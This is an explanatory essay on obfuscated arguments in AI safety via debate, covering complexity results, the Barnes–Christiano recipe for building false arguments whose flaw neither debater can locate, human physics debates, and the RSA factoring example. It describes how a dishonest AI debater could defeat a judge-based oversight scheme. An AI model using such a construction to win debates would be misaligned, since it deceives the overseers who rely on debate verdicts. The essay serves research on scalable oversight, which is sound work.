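# The cost of building false arguments that are hard to refute in AI debate

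## What the question asks and the ideas it rests on

AI safety via debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to check directly. Two systems argue about a question in front of a judge who knows less than either of them, and the judge's verdict becomes the training signal. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) based the proposal on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and added that whether this holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

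Obfuscated arguments are the best-known way for debate to fail. An obfuscated argument supports a false conclusion and contains a false step that neither debater can locate with a feasible amount of effort. The honest debater knows that its opponent is wrong but cannot show where. How much this matters depends on how much effort it takes to build such an argument, how much it takes to find the flaw, and whether a gap between the two exists for arguments generally or only on subjects with a special structure.

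### The debate game

In AI debate, both debaters see the question and state an answer. They take turns making brief statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss, but neither has to lie, because both may defend the same answer. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses code review as an example. One debater writes a large change to a program and the other reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The writer traces the function on that input and defends the result. The reviewer picks one step of the trace, where the function calls a library, and denies that the library behaves as the writer says. The writer points to the documentation. The reviewer replies that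 the production system runs a different version of the library from the one documented. The judge can now settle the debate by looking up the version number, without having read the change.

The example is based on a tree of claims. Each claim splits into subclaims, and this decomposition continues until every piece is simple enough for the judge. If each split has $q$ subclaims (its width) and the tree has depth $d$, there are $q^d$ pieces at the bottom, and a debate visits one of them. With $q = 2$ and $d = 20$, a debate reaches that piece through twenty choices, which replace checking all of the roughly one million pieces.

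Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, explained in a 2021 interview with Filan why a judge can learn about the rest of the tree from one path. One debater has the tree in mind, and the other follows a path down it, looking for a flawed leaf. If that path ends at a sound leaf, the judge has grounds to trust the whole tree.

The inference depends on the debater's ability to find the flaw. A debater that cannot tell which branch holds the flaw has to guess, and a random walk reaches a single bad leaf with probability $1/q^d$. In the example, that is one debate in a million, which is too rare to be a useful training signal.

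### When the honest side cannot choose a branch

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems in which people played the debaters and the judge. Barnes and Christiano had fixed many flaws in the rules, but none of the fixes stopped one kind of argument. Such an argument has a few false steps, it is too large for anyone to find one by checking steps at random, and neither debater knows where they are. Both debaters do know that the conclusion is false. ("Know" here means that the debater can work out the answer with feasible effort.) The most the honest debater can truthfully say is that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

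That reply is worth little, because a dishonest debater can also give it in response to a long, correct argument, insisting that there is a mistake somewhere and that finding it would take too much computation. The two cases look much the same to the judge. One debater vouches for a complicated argument, the other doubts it, and nearly every step the judge checks holds up.

If the judge sides with the doubter, honest debaters lose whenever the truth needs a long argument. This policy gives up what theorists call completeness, the property that an honest debater with a correct answer can win. If the judge instead trusts an argument until someone shows a flaw, obfuscated arguments win. That policy gives up soundness, the property that a dishonest debater with an incorrect answer cannot win, or cannot gain on average.

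*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines completeness and soundness for a debate in which A argues that a statement is true and B argues that it is false. A set of debate rules has completeness $c$ if, for every true statement, an honest A can get the judge to accept it with probability at least $c$, whatever B does. The rules have soundness $s$ if, for every false statement, an honest B can keep the probability that the judge accepts it to at most $s$, whatever A does. The definition requires $c$ to be above one half and $s$ to be below it. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap between them.

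The definition also limits the honest debaters' computing time, while the dishonest one may compute for as long as it likes. The 2025 paper on prover-estimator debate sets a different standard, in which soundness holds on average over a distribution of questions and the honest debater may use somewhat more compute than its opponent. The meaning of "the honest side can win" therefore depends on how much compute each side may use.

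### Four costs

The claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie" involves at least four quantities, although it sounds like a comparison of two. People discussing debate can easily shift from one quantity to another.

The build cost is the computation the dishonest debater spends to produce its argument. A second cost is the computation needed to learn that the conclusion is false, which can be tiny. For example, a reviewer who runs the program on one test and sees the wrong output knows that it has a bug. The search cost is the computation an opponent needs to locate a flaw, and a failed test may help only a little with that. The full-check cost is the computation needed to write out and check every step in a form the judge can follow. For the program, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

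Searching for the flaw never requires more computation than a full check, because a full check always finds it. Debate is useful when the search requires far less. When the two require about the same amount, there is no reason to use debate. Barnes and Christiano remark that anyone with that much computation could have both sides write out their entire proofs and run a checker over them.

The build cost has no such simple relation to the others. A dishonest debater needs to write only the subclaims along the path the debate takes, not the whole tree, provided it can keep splitting claims wherever its opponent looks. In the example with a million leaves, that is about 40 subclaims. This is one reason to suspect that false arguments take little effort to build, but it doesn't prove it, because the debater still has to find splits that hide the flaw from an equally able opponent.

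The difference between knowing that an argument is wrong and locating its flaw was already visible in 2018. Irving and colleagues suggested letting each debater read the other's internal activations, and observed that this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". If the argument is obfuscated, reading the activations would reveal that the conclusion is false but would not make the flaw easier to find. The dishonest debater does not know where the flaw is either, so its activations do not contain the location.

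### What debate could decide with unlimited debaters

Theorists describe what debate could do in principle using computational complexity theory, which sorts yes-or-no questions into classes by how the resources needed to answer them grow with the question's length $n$. Polynomial growth, such as $n^2$, counts as feasible, while exponential growth, such as $2^n$, does not. Four of these classes matter here.

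- P holds the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time.
- NP holds those where every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, however hard the certificate may be to find.
- MA is named after Merlin, who supplies a certificate and whom nobody should trust, and Arthur, who checks it. It resembles NP, except that the checker may toss coins and make occasional errors: for a "yes", some certificate passes with probability above two thirds, and for a "no", every certificate passes with probability below one third.
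- PSPACE holds the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it has to run for an exponentially long time.

Each class contains the ones listed before it. Most researchers believe that PSPACE is much larger than MA, though nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and put no limit on the debaters' computing power. This judge can decide the questions in P alone, and those in NP with evidence from one debater. If a second debater can reply, the question becomes whether the first has a statement that survives every possible reply, and each further round adds another layer of the same kind. With polynomially many rounds and optimal play, debate can decide every question in PSPACE.

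One of their illustrations shows both the strength of the result and its catch. Alice claims to know the exact number of primes below $2^n$, and she also states the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and Bob picks a half where it is. Alice splits that half in the same way, Bob picks again, and after $n$ rounds a single number remains, which the judge tests for primality. For $n = 1{,}000$, the judge does about a thousand rounds of simple arithmetic and one primality test.

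Bob has a much worse time of it. At every round he must know which half is wrong, and the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes about $2^{n/2}$ steps, here $2^{500}$, which no computer will ever perform. The theorem is untroubled by this because it assumes an unlimited Bob. A lying Alice, meanwhile, needs only to make up plausible numbers. (Her argument is not obfuscated in the strict sense. Without the true count, Bob may not even know that she is lying.)

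Later work suggests that the judge's share is even smaller. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that for every question debate can efficiently decide, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to $\log n$. For example, suppose a circuit of $m$ logic gates carries out a calculation. One debater writes down the value of every gate, the other names a gate whose value does not follow from its inputs, and the judge checks that gate. The judge reads $\log m + 3$ bits in all, or 23 bits for a million gates. On this analysis, human time is not the bottleneck. But the proof again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't address how much computation it takes to find the bad gate.

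### The retreat to MA

Irving and colleagues called their complexity results analogies and did not expect trained systems to solve everything in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano extended the result to NEXP, a class in which even the certificate may be exponentially long. They later explained that they had hoped a trained model might have compact concepts that settle a question quickly, even though the argument in human terms is exponentially long. Debate would then spell out for the judge only the parts in dispute.

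By 2020 they thought this was too optimistic. They wrote that if the honest debater has bounded computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that someone with the debater's resources could verify. In terms of complexity classes, debaters limited to P give trustworthy conclusions only for problems in MA.

An exchange under their post illustrates the reason. A reader proposed that each debater first write out its whole argument in language the judge understands, so that the opponent could quote any unsupported passage. Barnes agreed that this works, but only for arguments short enough to write down. The written argument serves as Merlin's certificate, so this approach cannot cover the exponentially large tree that made debate attractive.

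This judgement applies to the rules known in 2020 and does not rule out better ones. It is also more practical than the class names suggest. Barnes and Christiano think experts can justifiably be 90% confident far more often than they can write, in reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. The restriction had caused serious problems in their own human debates.

### Cheap lies or expensive ones

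One answer is that a false argument that is hard to refute takes little computation to build. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state in the 2025 paper that a dishonest debater can use an efficient strategy that forces an honest opponent to solve an intractable problem. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, which announced that work, Brown-Cohen and Irving wrote that an honest debater might need exponentially more computation than its opponent. If this holds generally, the gap between the computation needed to find a flaw and the computation needed to build the argument widens as arguments grow, and training debaters to win would teach them to obfuscate.

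Barnes and Christiano leaned toward the same view. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play could be intractable on some questions. The new finding in 2020 was that people arguing about physics could often create this situation deliberately, by building arguments from subclaims whose truth they did not know. That made a general dishonest strategy seem possible.

The rival answer is that building such a lie takes about as much effort as solving the problem it hides. An argument resists refutation only if it contains a hard problem, which the dishonest debater has to get from somewhere. Some subjects supply hard problems ready made. The standard example is factoring large numbers, and the general model is one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. In other subjects, the debater would have to search for subclaims that an equally capable opponent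 cannot settle, and the effort this takes might grow with the effort of the search it is meant to defeat. Easy obfuscation would then be limited to particular subjects, and judges might learn to distrust arguments that rely on them. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to recognise and forbid arguments that rely on factoring, but they doubted that the physics arguments could be told apart so easily.

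The physics debates cannot settle the matter, because the project produced examples of obfuscated arguments but did not measure how much effort it takes to find the flaws compared with writing the arguments. The 2025 paper cites the debates as showing that obfuscation emerged naturally and is a likely result of training in some settings. Barnes had described them more modestly to Filan, saying that the team wrote a number of these arguments, looked them over and thought the tactic would work in general. She said they had not robustly shown this by experiment, or established it in a way that other people should necessarily believe, although she was pessimistic herself. When a reader of the 2020 post asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, the reply was "Not systematically".

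## Building a false argument without knowing where it fails

A dishonest debater can build a false argument without knowing where the flaw is. It uses claims that it cannot prove or disprove, arranged so that if the conclusion is false, at least one of the claims must be false too. Barnes and Christiano sketched a general method for doing this and gave a small example in formal logic that allows an exact count of the false steps.

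### The recipe

The debater starts with an answer it has to defend, which may or may not be true, and repeats a short loop.

1. Pick a subclaim related to the answer. It should probably be true if the answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong.
2. Make sure the subclaim has enough content that anyone who assumed it, even wrongly, could use it to support the answer.
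3. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Assert the subclaim, and assert that it implies the answer.
5. When the opponent challenges one of these two assertions, treat that assertion as the new answer and go back to the start.

If the answer is false, the two assertions in step 4 cannot both be true, because together they would prove the answer. The opponent therefore knows that one of them is wrong. If the subclaim were 95% likely to be false, the opponent would attack it and usually be right, but at 50% the opponent can only guess which assertion to attack.

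Each time the opponent attacks an implication, the debater may assume the subclaim before it. After many rounds, either the debater is defending a true claim, or it has collected many false but relevant claims that it may assume, and with those it can easily defend a false conclusion. The debater doesn't need to know which of these is the case.

### One false leaf

In the formal version, $F$ is a false claim and $A$ is any proposition with an even chance of being true. The debater claims both $A$ and $A \Rightarrow F$ ("if $A$, then $F$"). An if-then statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since $F$ is false, $A \Rightarrow F$ is false if $A$ is true. If $A$ is false, then the debater's first claim is the false one. Exactly one claim is false in either case, and to find it the opponent has to decide whether $A$ is true.

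If the opponent challenges $A$, the debater takes a new proposition $B$, again equally likely to be true or false, and defends $A$ with the claims $B \Rightarrow A$ and $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$. If the opponent challenges $A \Rightarrow F$ instead, the debater does the same with a new proposition $C$. The tree now has four leaves, and the truth values of the propositions determine which leaf is false.

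| Truth values | The false leaf |
|---|---|
| $A$ false, $B$ true | $B \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ false, $B$ false | $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ true | $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |
| $A$ true, $C$ false | $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$ |

In the top two rows, $A$ is false, so $A \Rightarrow F$ is true. An if-then statement with a true second part is always true, so both leaves under $A \Rightarrow F$ are true. Under $A$, the leaf $B \Rightarrow A$ is false if $B$ is true. If $B$ is false, $B \Rightarrow A$ is true, so the leaf $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ is false because its first part is true and its second part is false. The other two rows work the same way, with $C$ in place of $B$. If the propositions are independent, each row has a probability of one quarter.

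The debater can split any claim $X$ into two subclaims, $P \Rightarrow X$ and $(P \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$, where $P$ is a fresh proposition. If $X$ is true, both subclaims are true. If $X$ is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on whether $P$ is true. If the debater starts from a false claim and keeps splitting every subclaim to depth $d$, exactly one of the $2^d$ leaves is false.

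The second claim has a clumsy form because if the debater defended $A$ with just $B$ and $B \Rightarrow A$, a true $A$ might rest on a false $B$. With that simpler split at every level, about a third of the leaves in a deep tree would be false, so an opponent choosing at random would reach a false leaf in about a third of debates. The recipe prevents this by requiring that the subclaim probably be true if the answer is right. The claim $B \Rightarrow A$ meets this requirement because it is certain to be true if $A$ is true, and has even odds of being true if $A$ is false.

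The clumsy form grows quickly. The claim $(P \Rightarrow X) \Rightarrow X$ contains $X$ twice, so the formula roughly doubles in length every time the opponent challenges that side. If a debate starting from $A$ always went that way, the formula would have $2^{20} - 1$ letters at depth 20, which is more than a million. The debater can avoid this by naming the parts. If $G$ stands for $B \Rightarrow A$, the long claim becomes $G \Rightarrow A$, and each round adds only one definition. The rules for debates between people already had such a device. *Writeup*, the account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of the project's work in late 2019, describes a notation that lets a debater label a piece of text and use the label later to save space.

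The argument is also simpler than the arrows make it look. $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$ is logically equivalent to "$A$ or $B$", and $B \Rightarrow A$ to "$A$ or not $B$". Since $F$ is false, each leaf at depth $d$ is equivalent to the claim that $d$ propositions do not have one particular combination of truth values. Only one of the $2^d$ possible combinations is the actual one, so all the leaves but one are true.

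### What the opponent has to do

In a 20-level debate, the dishonest debater writes about 40 claims but has to come up with only 20 new propositions. An opponent who checked one leaf a minute without stopping would need two years to finish. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that the opponent can do no better than guess at random.

This holds only if the opponent has no information about the propositions. In the logic example, finding the false leaf is the same task as deciding the propositions on the path to it. An opponent who can tell whether $A$ is true knows which half of the tree contains the false leaf, and deciding $B$ or $C$ determines the next branch. After $d$ decisions, the opponent reaches the false leaf.

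An opponent can therefore find the flaw by checking $2^d$ leaves or by deciding $d$ propositions, whichever takes less work. If deciding a proposition takes a day, the opponent finds the flaw in a tree of 20 levels within 20 days, and an extra level doubles the number of leaves but adds only one day. So a deep tree makes the flaw hard to find only if the propositions are also hard to decide.

Partial knowledge also helps the opponent a lot. An opponent that judges each proposition correctly 90% of the time, independently, reaches the flaw in about 12% of debates over 20 levels, which is often enough for a training signal. At 60% accuracy, it reaches the flaw about once in 27,000 debates, compared with once in a million by guessing. The dishonest debater therefore needs propositions that an equally capable opponent can judge hardly better than chance.

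The 2020 rules also penalized guessing by taking a small part of a debater's score when it chose where the debate went next. Barnes told Filan that an honest debater can accept these losses because it recovers the points when it exposes the flaw, while a dishonest one keeps losing points as it searches for mistakes that do not exist. Against an obfuscated argument, however, the honest debater keeps losing points and almost never recovers them.

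The dishonest debater may need only a draw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way to force one. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about draws as about losses, because debates that always end in a draw are useless.

### Where undecided subclaims come from

In the logic example, $A$ doesn't have to be related to $F$. The debater could let $A$ be the claim that some beach has an odd number of grains of sand, and the proof would still be valid. Few judges would accept that, so the recipe also requires subclaims that are relevant to the answer and sound honest. Meeting these conditions is most of the work of building a real argument, and the formal version leaves them out.

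Sometimes the question itself supplies the subclaims. Barnes and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether any string of zeros and ones satisfies a certain condition. The honest debater has an argument that such a string must exist, but the argument does not produce it. The dishonest debater says that there is none and splits the claim into cases, for instance that no string beginning with 0 satisfies the condition and that no string beginning with 1 does. If exactly one string satisfies it, each of its unknown digits is an undecided proposition. They are all relevant, and the debater pays nothing to find them. (An argument that RSA-2048, a large number nobody can factor, has no prime factors works in this way.)

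This example also ends better than the one in formal logic. If the condition is easy to test, the last claim concerns a single string and the judge can check it. In the logic example, the last claim is still about propositions that nobody can decide, so the judge can only say that it is very probably true.

Imprecise knowledge can also keep a debater from knowing where its argument fails. In a second example from Barnes and colleagues, both debaters can count exactly how many numbers in a short interval have some property. They can only estimate the count for longer intervals, except for one very long interval whose exact total they know. The dishonest debater overstates this total by $k$. It estimates the count for each half of the interval, then raises both estimates equally until they add up to the false total. On average, each estimate is too high by $k/2$. The honest debater has the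 same estimation method, so it can't tell which half to attack and picks one at random.

The overstatement halves each time the interval does. With $k = 8$ and 20 halvings, the honest debater can expect to find $8/2^{20}$ errors in the final interval, or about one in every 131,000 debates, so the final count is nearly always correct. The dishonest debater makes two estimates and does a little arithmetic per round. To be sure of finding an error, the honest debater would have to count about a million short intervals, which is the full check that debate was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument is obfuscated in the strict sense, because both debaters know from the start that the total is wrong. The number of intervals that could contain an error stops growing once they are short enough to count exactly. If the debaters could do that after three halvings, there would be only eight intervals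 to search.

For most questions, which don't involve unknown strings or estimated counts, the dishonest debater has to find its own subclaims. The obvious way to check whether an opponent could decide a proposition in a day is to spend a day trying to decide it. Approving 20 propositions this way would take the debater 20 days, plus the time spent on propositions it rejected. The opponent could settle the same 20 propositions in about 20 days, so the debater would spend at least as long building the argument as the opponent would spend refuting it. This favours the view that false arguments take a lot of work to build.

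The debater could skip the testing, though. Suppose one in four relevant propositions is too hard for either side to decide. A debater who picks propositions without testing them then needs about 80 levels, or 160 short claims, to include 20 hard ones. The opponent can decide the 60 easy propositions but still has to guess at the other 20, and the debater never has to find out which ones are hard. On this estimate, the length of the argument depends on how common hard propositions are among those that sound relevant, which may vary a lot between subjects.

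It also matters whether the propositions are independent. Facts about one physical system tend to be closely connected, so a single insight, such as that the system loses no energy, could settle a dozen of them at once. If all the propositions in a 20-level tree depend on one such insight, the flaw has two possible locations rather than a million. Whether the recipe works for arbitrary answers therefore depends on how the things the debaters know are connected, which the recipe does not specify.

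### The physics debates

The project at OpenAI took its questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need careful use of concepts and little mathematics. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the reader has to work out whether the water level goes down, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. An honest debater defended the right answer, and a second debater defended a clearly worse one. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. Early debates in free text did not work reliably, even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them, so the team moved to structured rounds in which each side made a few short claims.

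Barnes and Christiano later screened judges with a test, accepting people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics problem wrong. This gave them attentive judges who found the debate questions hard.

Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts out of two pipes. She was confident that without friction both pipes would squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she used the Bernoulli principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and squirted farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but could not identify the flaw. Barnes and colleagues write that she could have used the perpetual motion argument instead, which is simpler and more compelling. But the judge would then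 have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, and the team doubted that this would work in subjects the judge did not understand.

That argument took little effort to build, since it needed only a textbook principle and a few inferences from it. It was also short enough for the honest side to examine every step, so its size was not what kept them from finding the flaw. Someone who understood fluid mechanics better might have found it in minutes. The case is good evidence that two equally informed debaters can get stuck, but weaker evidence that finding the flaw would take anyone a lot of work.

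The arguments from 2020 are closer to the recipe. Barnes and Christiano published three trees of questions, about an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Each node holds a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to its subquestions are supposed to imply its own dishonest answer. The tree has a flaw if that implication fails somewhere, or if a dishonest answer is obviously worse than the honest answer to the same question. Barnes and Christiano reported that at the early branch points they could not tell which half contained the mistake, and that they saw no easy way to find it except by looking at every node. As far as they could tell, they could build such a tree for every physics question they were studying. A reader noticed that in the ball example the honest debater had spread its doubt evenly over the parts, as a person would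 if they knew only that the conclusion was false.

For comparison, Barnes and Christiano published two partial trees for honest arguments. They had expanded less than half of each and already had around 30 nodes. In one tree, on a question about three icebergs, they had reached a leaf in only one branch, and they thought the honest side would probably lose if the judge ruled on one particular node. In the other, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96%. A judge would often have to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater there, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

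Those four percentage points compound over many steps. If a dishonest debater put 4% of doubt on each of 30 independent steps, the chance that all of them hold would be 29%. With 99% confidence in each step, it would still be only 74%. Small doubts like these can defeat a correct argument unless it still holds when a few steps fail, a property Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability.

It is hard to say how far the physics results generalise. The team looked for questions that had no simple, decisive argument for the right answer, and it avoided formal mathematics, where it was fairly confident that debate would work. Obfuscation might be much less effective on questions that do have such an argument. The structured rules may also have made obfuscation more prominent by ruling out other dishonest tactics. Its value was less clear in free-text debates, because a dishonest debater could instead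 be ambiguous, misread its opponent or change the subject.

The missing experiment is to give the trees to physicists who have not seen them and compare how long they take to find the flaw with how long the tree took to write. Barnes said she would be excited to see such experiments, but added that machine-learning models might be able to use the strategy even if people are not naturally good at it. Human debaters' failure to build these arguments would then be weak evidence of what trained models could do.

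### Debating whether an argument is suspicious

Barnes and Christiano looked for features that would identify obfuscated arguments. They considered whether the argument differs from the reasoning that led the debater to its belief. Honest arguments often differ in this way too, because an expert who relied on intuition or a shortcut has to spell out the whole case for the judge. They also considered the argument's length and the number of steps that all have to hold, but the honest physics trees were also long and had many such steps.

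A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but worried that the grounds for suspicion may be hard to defend in a debate. An expert who has solved many physics problems may feel that one approach will get messy and that another is cleaner, but have only that experience to offer a judge. Debate is better suited to knowledge from step-by-step reasoning than to knowledge from seeing patterns in many examples. The dishonest debater only needs the argument to look normal to the judge, even if the expert on the other side finds it odd.

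How odd a false argument looks depends on the subject. Barnes told Filan that in a debate about mechanics she might find an argument fishy because arguments from energy are generally simpler than mechanical ones, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable line of argument looks like. A judge has the same difficulty whenever the debaters know far more about the subject than the judge does, and debate is meant for those cases.

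## The factoring example

The simplest obfuscated argument that Barnes and Christiano give comes from a debate about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater argues that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, and the dishonest debater argues that it has none. The honest debater can prove its own answer quickly, but it would have to factor the number to find the false step in its opponent's argument, and nobody has publicly done that.

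### The debate with a four-digit number

The same debate works with 8051, which is 83 × 97, if neither debater knows the factors.

The honest debater uses a Fermat test. By Fermat's little theorem, if $N$ is an odd prime, then $2^{N-1}$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by $N$. The debater computes the remainder of $2^{8050}$ divided by 8051 with twelve squarings, doubling after some of them and keeping only the remainder each time. The result is 2274, which proves that 8051 is not prime because it isn't 1. (A remainder of 1 would not have proved that 8051 is prime, since a few composite numbers, such as 341, also give 1.) The calculation does not reveal the factors, 83 and 97.

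The dishonest debater argues that 8051 is prime. Every composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root, and the square root of 8051 is about 89.7, so the debater only has to rule out the primes up to 89. The debater makes four claims that would together rule them out.

| "No prime factor from ..." | Primes in the interval | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 22 | 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17, 19 | Yes |
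| 23 to 44 | 23, 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 | Yes |
| 45 to 66 | 47, 53, 59, 61 | Yes |
| 67 to 89 | 67, 71, 73, 79, 83, 89 | No |

The honest debater knows that one of the claims is false because it has proved that 8051 is composite. But the proof doesn't indicate which one, so the debater starts dividing. If it tries the primes in order, 22 of them fail before 83 works. A debater that could always pick the false claim without dividing could factor quickly. It would attack that claim, let the opponent split the interval, and repeat until one number was left.

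Barnes and Christiano's own version has only two claims, that there is no prime factor less than some number $X$ and that there is none greater. They choose $X$ so that the debaters find the two claims equally likely. Taken literally, this doesn't quite work, because one prime factor of RSA-2048 is below the square root and the other is above it. If $X$ is above the square root, the first claim must be false, and if $X$ is below it, the second must be. The honest debater would therefore know which claim to attack in the first round, although not in later ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a post that extends the theory of doubly-efficient debate, divides the whole range up to $N$ into many intervals, at most two of which contain a factor. If the range stops at the square root, as in the table, only one interval contains a factor.

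### What it costs to find the false interval

For RSA-2048, the Fermat test takes about 2,000 squarings, which a laptop does in a fraction of a second. Primality testing in general takes polynomial time. The dishonest debater also needs little computation. If it halves the interval whenever the opponent attacks, it reaches a single number after about 1,024 rounds and 2,048 claims, all of which a few lines of code can generate. An honest debater that guessed every time would have about one chance in $2^{1024}$ of ending at the factor.

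It can do better than guess, though. Someone might notice that 8051 is $90^2 - 7^2$, which equals $(90 - 7)(90 + 7)$, and have both factors without trying a single interval. That shortcut is slow when the primes are far apart, but there are others. The best known method for numbers like RSA-2048 on ordinary computers is the number field sieve, whose running time grows roughly as

$$\exp\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln \ln N)^{2/3}\right).$$

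This grows faster than any polynomial in the number of digits but slower than an exponential. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking a 2048-bit key is about as hard as trying $2^{107}$ possibilities. So the search takes far fewer steps than there are places where the flaw could be, but still too many to carry out.

The largest numbers people have factored give an idea of how far. In September 2026 Eric Lu, of Cognition, factored the 260-digit RSA-260. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, the work took about 4,900 days of GPU time, worth roughly $414,000. The same month Stephen Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the factors of the 270-digit RSA-896. Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI* puts that computation at about 30 GPU-years, which would cost about $900,000 at Lu's prices. Neither result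 came from a faster algorithm.

Cook estimates that factoring RSA-2048 would take about ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. That would be around 130 billion GPU-years, or $4 quadrillion. By contrast, Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs* program factors a 100-digit RSA number in under a minute on one GPU. The right size of number for obfuscation by factoring therefore depends on the opponent's budget.

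The difficulty of factoring also depends on the opponent's hardware. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could factor in polynomial time, and estimates of how large a machine this would take have been falling. In 2021 Gidney and Ekerå estimated 20 million qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) running for eight hours. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits*, cut this to under a million, running for less than a week. Xue and Covey (2026), in *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*, designed a machine with half a million qubits spread over many modules. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) cites another design from the same year that needs 100,000.

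A team led by researchers at the French company Alice & Bob gives an even lower estimate of 22,593 qubits running for 3.14 days. According to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*, this assumes qubits that go 100 years without one kind of error, while the company has reached an average of 44 minutes. Nobody has built a machine that could run any of these designs.

No one has proved that ordinary computers need this long. The theorems about factoring time set an upper limit on how long some algorithm takes, whereas a liar needs a proof that no algorithm is fast enough. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) describes a recent upper limit, from an AI-written Google proof that still awaits checking. The proof would guarantee a running time of the same general form as the number field sieve's, but with 105 in place of 1.92,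 so it wouldn't help anyone factor RSA-2048.

In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had found a polynomial-time method for factoring. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* reported that the Anthropic paper some people took for the breakthrough was not about RSA. Even a real polynomial-time method might not help the honest debater. IlSoftware.it's *L'AI ha davvero violato RSA* gives the example of an algorithm that takes $n^{10}$ steps for an $n$-bit number. For RSA-2048, a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 41 million years.

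### Whether a judge would be taken in

Barnes and Christiano did not think this argument would make debate fail in practice, because the two sides' arguments look so different. The honest debater could explain that checking a primality proof is much easier than factoring. The opponent should have been able to find any mistake in the proof, so its failure to find one is evidence that the proof is sound. The same inference doesn't help the dishonest debater, because an opponent could easily miss a factor that exists.

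The honest argument is also short enough to check in full. For 8051, it consists of the proof of Fermat's theorem and twelve lines of arithmetic. For RSA-2048, it has about 2,000 lines with very long numbers, which the judge could give to a computer. A reader asked under the post why the judge couldn't verify every step of the honest argument, and for the factoring question there is no obvious reason. The two positions are "almost symmetrical", as Barnes and Christiano call them, only for a judge who can't check either argument completely.

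The example is a more serious problem for debates in which only one side presents an argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers rules under which the first debater writes out its steps, the second picks one to challenge, and the first then expands that step. The second debater cannot present its own proof, so its Fermat test doesn't help. It has to name an interval, and it can only be sure of naming the right one by checking them all, which removes the saving in computation that the rules were meant to provide. Factoring shows that a dishonest debater can create this situation with little computation, and this one case refutes a general guarantee for those rules.

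The factoring example is not enough to show that the trick is common. Barnes and Christiano put more weight on their physics arguments, where they saw no such difference in appearance. They also point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

### How unusual factoring is

In a comment on the 2024 post, Barnes suggested that a more hopeful line of research would be to show that obfuscated arguments are possible only in circumstances people can identify. A dishonest debater has to spread the probability of error over many leaves. This is easy with prime factors, but she thought it plausible that it is "often knowably hard". As a test case, she proposed trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing itself.

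The calculation for 8051 shows why that might be difficult. Suppose a dishonest debater wants the test to end in 1 instead of 2274. Each of the twelve remainders follows from the one before, so the debater has to write a wrong number somewhere. The honest debater repeats the calculation and points to the first line where the two calculations differ. Finding the flaw takes about as much work as writing the argument did, and adding more lines doesn't change that. The dishonest debater could still give up on this calculation and return to intervals, so a full answer would have to cover every way of arguing for the false conclusion.

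Barnes also considered knowledge that a model has learned from many examples, such as how to translate a language. An honest debater may have no step-by-step argument for such knowledge. But she suspected that a liar would have trouble too, because a false account of what the words mean would soon contradict itself.

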